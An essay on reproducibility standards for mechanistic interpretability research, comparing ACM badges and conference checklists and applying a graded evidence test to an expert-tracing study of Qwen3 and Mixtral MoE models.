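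Recomputing a result from existing data is hard to classify. ACM counts raw data and analysis scripts as artifacts, so its definition, read literally, says that a reader who recalculates +0.400 from the rows has obtained the same result with the authors' artifacts. For studies of human subjects, the archived policy accepts a close inspection of the protocol and an independent analysis of the collected data. That makes sense when repeating a study means recruiting people again, but researchers can rerun the same prompts on a language model in an afternoon. Anyone reporting a check should therefore say what they did, for example "we reran the scripts on the same checkpoint", and use the standard terms only to supplement that description.

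### Badges, and how closely results must agree

ACM awards three kinds of badges, and a paper can earn any of them without the others. The scheme is optional for journals and conferences, and ACM recommends making it optional for authors too.

The "Artifacts Available" badge requires a permanent public archive with a DOI or link, and a personal web page doesn't qualify. The files can be just the data behind the figures, and nobody needs to have run them. "Artifacts Evaluated" requires reviewers to confirm that the files are documented, consistent with the paper, complete and able to run. The third type of badge is for results. According to sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for systems researchers, the current "Results Reproduced" badge requires someone other than the authors to obtain the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts. ETAPS, a group of software conferences, also bases its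 badges on the current ACM version.

For a results badge, ACM requires reproduced results to agree with the originals within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and any differences should leave the paper's main claims unchanged. ACM SIGMOD, which runs a database conference, tells authors that its reviewers check whether the overall behaviour supports the paper's conclusions, for instance that one algorithm is much faster than another. The reviewers don't expect identical running times on different hardware.

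Checking only whether a replication reaches the same conclusion can be too lenient for causal tracing. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on interpretability projects, many of them written by AI agents. In one project, which traced how a model predicts acronyms, the evaluator found a circuit that overlapped with the original, so a reviewer who checked only the conclusion might pass the project. But the score for how well the circuit matched the model was 0.72 instead of the original 0.66, and the gap appeared in all three evaluation runs. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap, and the paper treats it as a sign of a problem in the original evaluation.

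A claim about which component matters can hold despite a 9 per cent difference in results, but the difference still needs an explanation. If the code computed the wrong quantity, the same error may lead the next study that uses the code to a wrong conclusion.

### What the conference checklists ask

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a completed checklist to their papers. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) includes the checklist's full guidelines with its answers. NeurIPS doesn't require code, but every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Code and data can meet this requirement, as can detailed instructions, a hosted model or a released checkpoint.

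Under the guidelines, authors who introduce a new language model should give others a way to access or rebuild it, such as an open dataset. If the model is closed, access may be limited to registered users, but other researchers should still have some way to check the results. A paper can't be rejected just for leaving out code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark.

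Other items cover the details that matter in a rerun. Authors who provide code should give the exact command and software environment. All authors should state which version of an existing dataset or model they used, what kind of processor and how much memory each experiment needed, and how long it ran. They should also explain which source of variation any error bars capture. Woydt and colleagues could answer the hardware question by listing a single eight-core PC with no GPU, but an MoE model requires a longer answer, and readers need it more.

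ACL conferences, including EMNLP, use the Responsible NLP Research checklist to ask authors for the number of parameters in each model, the total computing budget and the computing infrastructure. They also ask for the experimental settings and the settings of any existing packages, and whether the reported figures come from a single run.

Authors fill in both checklists themselves, so a "yes" means they believe the information is there, but no one may have tried to use it. NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" and explain why, although according to its guidelines, reviewers will view a "no" about reproducibility unfavorably.

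### Two cases of missing weights

The standard for a paper that releases no weights should depend on whether it studied someone else's public model or one that its authors trained and kept private.

Lu and colleagues used checkpoints that others had published. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base came from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Mixtral-8x7B came from Mistral AI. By ACM's definition, the checkpoints aren't artifacts of the tracing study, because Lu and colleagues didn't create them and the experiment didn't generate them. A second copy of the same 61 GB would add little. A pinned revision, which identifies one exact version of the files, can stand in for a copy as long as the original stays online.

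For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of MoE models to find out how the number of experts affects memorization and reasoning. They used public training data and gave reviewers the source code when they submitted the paper to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but withheld the checkpoints because the files were too large to share anonymously. They also withheld the training logs to preserve anonymity. According to the current version of the paper, the checkpoints, code and logs are open.

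At submission, the package arguably met the NeurIPS standard, since a reviewer could in principle have rebuilt the models. In practice that was out of reach. One configuration has a width of 1,024, 16 layers and 16 active experts per layer. Each expert has three matrices of 1,024 by 2,048, so the active experts alone have about 1.6 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and the training set had 125 billion tokens:

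$$6 \times 1.6 \times 10^9 \times 125 \times 10^9 = 1.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

That much arithmetic would take one H100 two weeks at its theoretical peak, and it covers one model out of dozens. The whole Qwen3 tracing experiment needs about a millionth as much arithmetic.

Retraining could still test the paper's main finding, which concerns trends across many models, but it couldn't test a claim about a single expert. Experts get their roles during training from random starting values, so expert 69 in a retrained model would be a different network with the same number. Even with the same starting values, rounding differences over billions of tokens would probably lead to different weights. If an expert-level study uses a model that its researchers trained and didn't release, nobody else can check the claim, however good the scripts are. The result of such a study should be called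 reproducible only if the checkpoint is available.

### When a public checkpoint changes or disappears

A public checkpoint depends on a company or host that has no obligation to the study. The developer can upload corrected files under the same name or take the model down. Pinning a revision protects against replacement but not removal. ACM accepts only archives with a declared plan for permanent access, which a link to a developer's download page does not provide.

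The simplest protection is to keep a private copy of the models, with a checksum for each file. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 together take up 154 GB, which fits on a cheap external drive. Both have Apache 2.0 licences, so anyone may redistribute them.

For larger models, authors could archive only the part that their claim depends on. An expert patch at the final position of layer 44 affects nothing before that layer. If Qwen3's layers are numbered from zero, a reader needs only layers 44 to 47 and the matrix that produces the logits, or about 6 GB of weights. The authors would also have to save the final token's hidden state as it enters the expert layer, and the values that attention in the last three layers reads from earlier tokens. The reader could then repeat every expert patch in the layer on a gaming card, but not the noise or the choice of layer. A patch in an earlier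 layer requires more of the model. For Mixtral's layer 19, the reader would need 13 of the 32 layers, or about 38 GB.

A hosted model is the least durable option NeurIPS accepts for making results reproducible. The host can serve a different model under the same name, change the model's numerical precision or close the service. Authors who rely on a hosted model should publish the clean logits for a few prompts, so that later users can test whether the service still runs the same model.

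### The case for scripts and rows

Some researchers would accept a study like this one on the basis of its scripts and row-level results, a position close to the NeurIPS rule. Everything needed for a rerun is public, and authors can't control whether anyone else has the time or GPUs to do one. Requiring more would penalize authors for other people's lack of interest. Readers can already use the row-level results to check the statistics and the selection of the expert, and they can read the code if they suspect a faulty hook.

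However, files that look complete often don't run. *The Story is Not the Science* found that execution failures were common, including missing packages and mismatched array shapes when code accessed a model's internals. Agents wrote many of the repositories it examined, so human-written code may fail at a different rate. But expert-level tracing is also most likely to break where it accesses a model's internals, and library updates have already broken older hooks.

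Someone reading the code can also easily miss a single misplaced line in a hook. Scripts and rows are enough to make a study checkable, but they don't show that anyone has checked it.

### Waiting for an outside rerun

A stricter view is that a result should count only after someone outside the team has obtained it. ACM comes close to this when it calls an experimental result "not fully established unless it can be independently reproduced", though this requires that reproduction be possible, not that anyone has done it. ACM requires an actual repetition only for its results badges. If an editor awards a badge after publication, the evidence must be a peer-reviewed paper reporting the repetition.

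Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way to audit experiments. They worry that people responsible for medical or autonomous systems can't tell which findings to trust. They propose a public platform for reproductions, failed attempts and partial results, which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. A rerun of the Qwen3 experiment could be in such a thread, where a search for papers wouldn't find it. They also mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

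The best argument for this view is that a team repeating its own experiment can miss the same errors each time. All 25 selections of expert 69 used the same team's hooks, and repeating them 25 more times wouldn't expose an error in those hooks. A rerun also costs only about $12 of GPU time here if it needs no debugging.

But a strict rule would make a result's status depend on who is interested in it. Findings about trillion-weight models might never count, because few outsiders can run them. Rerunning the original scripts also wouldn't remove the authors' blind spots. ACM describes repetition with the authors' artifacts as an important first step but a weak form of what it wants. Lan and colleagues ask for guidelines that set minimum requirements rather than a strict rule, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

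It seems reasonable to let an unrepeated result guide further research, provided people describe it as unrepeated. Someone who plans to edit or certify a model based on the result about expert 69 should rerun the experiment first.

### Other models instead of exact reruns

Others would use the GPU time to study new models, because few people care about layer 44 of one 2025 checkpoint for its own sake, and developers will replace it anyway. If independently written code finds the same pattern in five other models, a small error in the first study hardly matters. Reproducing the Qwen3 results to three decimal places is wasted effort if the pattern appears in no other model.

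Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, and that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Exact reruns of the first two studies could have confirmed all their numbers without resolving the contradiction.

A different result on a new model is hard to interpret. The contrast between Qwen3 and Mixtral, for example, could come from real differences between the models or from a bug in one set of hooks. Rerunning the experiment on the original checkpoint is the easiest way to rule out a bug. Without that rerun, a failed replication on a third model would be just as hard to interpret.

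It is also unclear what would count as the same finding in another model. Expert 69 exists only in Qwen3, so the finding to replicate could be that one expert beats the other active ones, that the expert sits in one of the last layers, or that it helps mainly with places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) takes up this general problem. Until there is an agreed answer, researchers replicating the finding in another model should state their criterion before the experiment starts.

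Exact reruns also matter more to some readers than to others. A company that has deployed a particular checkpoint needs to know whether the result holds for that checkpoint, which evidence from five other models can't establish.

### A graded test

Judging authors and claims separately resolves much of this disagreement. Authors can control whether their work is checkable, so checkability is a fair standard for publication. A claim needs tests, and a broader claim needs more of them. The test of adequacy below combines the standards and arguments above, and no conference or publisher has adopted it.

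| What the claim says | Evidence that would be adequate |
|---|---|
| The published averages follow from the recorded cases | Complete rows, analysis scripts and a recomputation |
| An expert has this effect on these prompts in this checkpoint | A pinned revision, full settings, and an outside rerun that matches within a preset tolerance and passes the hook tests |
| The effect extends to other prompts of the same kind in this checkpoint | All of that, plus new noise draws and new facts, with independently written hooks |
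| Models of one design or family behave this way | Several checkpoints from separate training runs, with the criterion set in advance |
| MoE models in general behave this way | Many models of different designs and developers, tested by more than one group, with the failures reported |

The lower rows of the table still need some exact checking, but less of it per model. For a claim based on a dozen models, rerunning two or three chosen at random would be enough, because an error in one model would change the general conclusion very little, and an error in the shared hooks would probably show up in whichever models were rerun.

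A simple calculation shows why general claims need so many models. If a pattern appears in all $n$ models tested, the largest share of exceptions that is still compatible with this at 95 per cent confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With two models, $p$ is 78 per cent, and with 12 it is 22 per cent. Both figures assume that the researcher drew the models at random from all those of interest. Real samples are less representative, because researchers choose models that are popular and fit their hardware. Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models before claiming that individual units in MoE designs tend to respond to one concept at a time. Twelve models support a general claim much better than two do, but they still leave room for quite a few exceptions.

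A claim that something doesn't always happen is easier to support because one sound counterexample is enough. The evidence for that one model has to be strong, but the number of models tested hardly matters.

### What Lu and colleagues documented

The paper by Lu and colleagues describes its statistical procedure unusually well, including how they chose the facts, the layer and the expert, and how they calculated each interval. It describes the machine and the software in much less detail.

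| Item | What the paper gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Shuffling seed, both filter thresholds, case IDs in the artifact | Nothing important |
| Noise | Scale and a seed for each case | Device and number format used to draw it |
| Selection of layer and expert | The full rule and the activity threshold | Nothing important |
| Controls | Number per case and how they qualify | A seed for the random choice, in the protocol table |
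| Statistics | Numbers of resamples, and the unit resampled | Little that affects the conclusions |
| Models | Exact model names | Checkpoint revisions |
| Software | None | Library versions, experts backend, number format |
| Hardware | Thanks to Google for cloud credits | Type and number of processors, running time |

Some of the missing details may be in the scripts. A requirements file would give the library versions, and the line that loads the model would probably give the number format. Readers should be able to identify the controls from the rows, even without a seed.

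Obtaining those files may be the first obstacle. The paper refers to a "supplementary artifact" but gives no link to it. The study's publication page at the Munich Center for Machine Learning links to a DOI but not to code or data. Conference proceedings often include supplementary files, so the artifact may become public when EMNLP opens on 24 October. Until then, readers without access can request it from the corresponding author, whose address is in the paper.

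Judging by its paper and publication page, the study therefore doesn't yet meet the ACM criteria for "Artifacts Available". A deposit in a public archive with a DOI would fix that. The study offers a reasonable avenue for reproduction under the NeurIPS guidelines, which don't apply to an EMNLP paper, but it leaves out the model versions and computing resources. The ACL checklist also covers computing resources. Authors submit their checklist answers separately from the paper, so they may have reported the resources there.

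These gaps are more inconvenient than fatal, because a reader can recover most of the settings by trial and error. But that could take hours, and listing the settings would have taken minutes.

Lu and colleagues also disclose that they used GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant, and that they checked the analyses and verified the results themselves. This is very different from the agent-written projects in *The Story is Not the Science*, and it isn't a reason to distrust the numbers. It does make independently written hooks a little more valuable, because people can overlook errors in code they didn't write line by line.

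### Applying the test

The published averages nearly meet the first standard. A reader with the artifact could recompute them in an afternoon. The figures that can be checked from the paper alone mostly agree.

Expert 69's effect on the original prompts is documented almost adequately but has not been tested enough. The original team's replay nearly matched their first result, which is good evidence of repeatability in ACM's sense but not of reproducibility. The claim deserves provisional acceptance because it is modest, survived several controls, and would take little work to refute if it were false.

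The evidence that the effect extends to other prompts is better than in many studies, because nearly all the validation facts in the 512-case extension were new. But the same team ran the extension with the same kind of corruption and the same dataset. Lan and colleagues suggest auditing activation patching on several prompt distributions, and CounterFact is only one. New noise draws and a test with swapped subjects would test this claim better than another 500 CounterFact records.

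Lu and colleagues make no claim about how MoE models in general store or recall facts, so they don't need to test a dozen models. A later paper that cites expert 69 as evidence that fine-grained MoE models have specialized fact experts would be making a general claim based on one checkpoint.

Their main conclusion is of the easier kind. They argue that restoring a layer's output doesn't necessarily mean one expert is responsible, and they use Mixtral as the counterexample. The Mixtral experiment therefore matters more to this conclusion than the Qwen3 one, but it also has the larger unexplained problem, which is the mismatch between the union patch and the layer patch.

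It also tested few candidates. Two experts were active in each of the 128 discovery cases, which gave 256 expert slots, and an expert had to fill at least 64 to be eligible. Expert 6 filled 91, leaving 165, so at most two other experts could have qualified. At least five of the layer's eight experts were therefore ineligible.

Most of the effect for each fact might come from a single expert that differs between facts, which an average for expert 6 wouldn't reveal. In the validation cases where expert 6 was active, complete rows should contain the rescues for both active experts, so a reader could count how often one of them accounts for nearly all of the pair's effect. In the other 45 cases, the rows may cover only one of the two active experts, and completing them would take at most 45 more patched runs.
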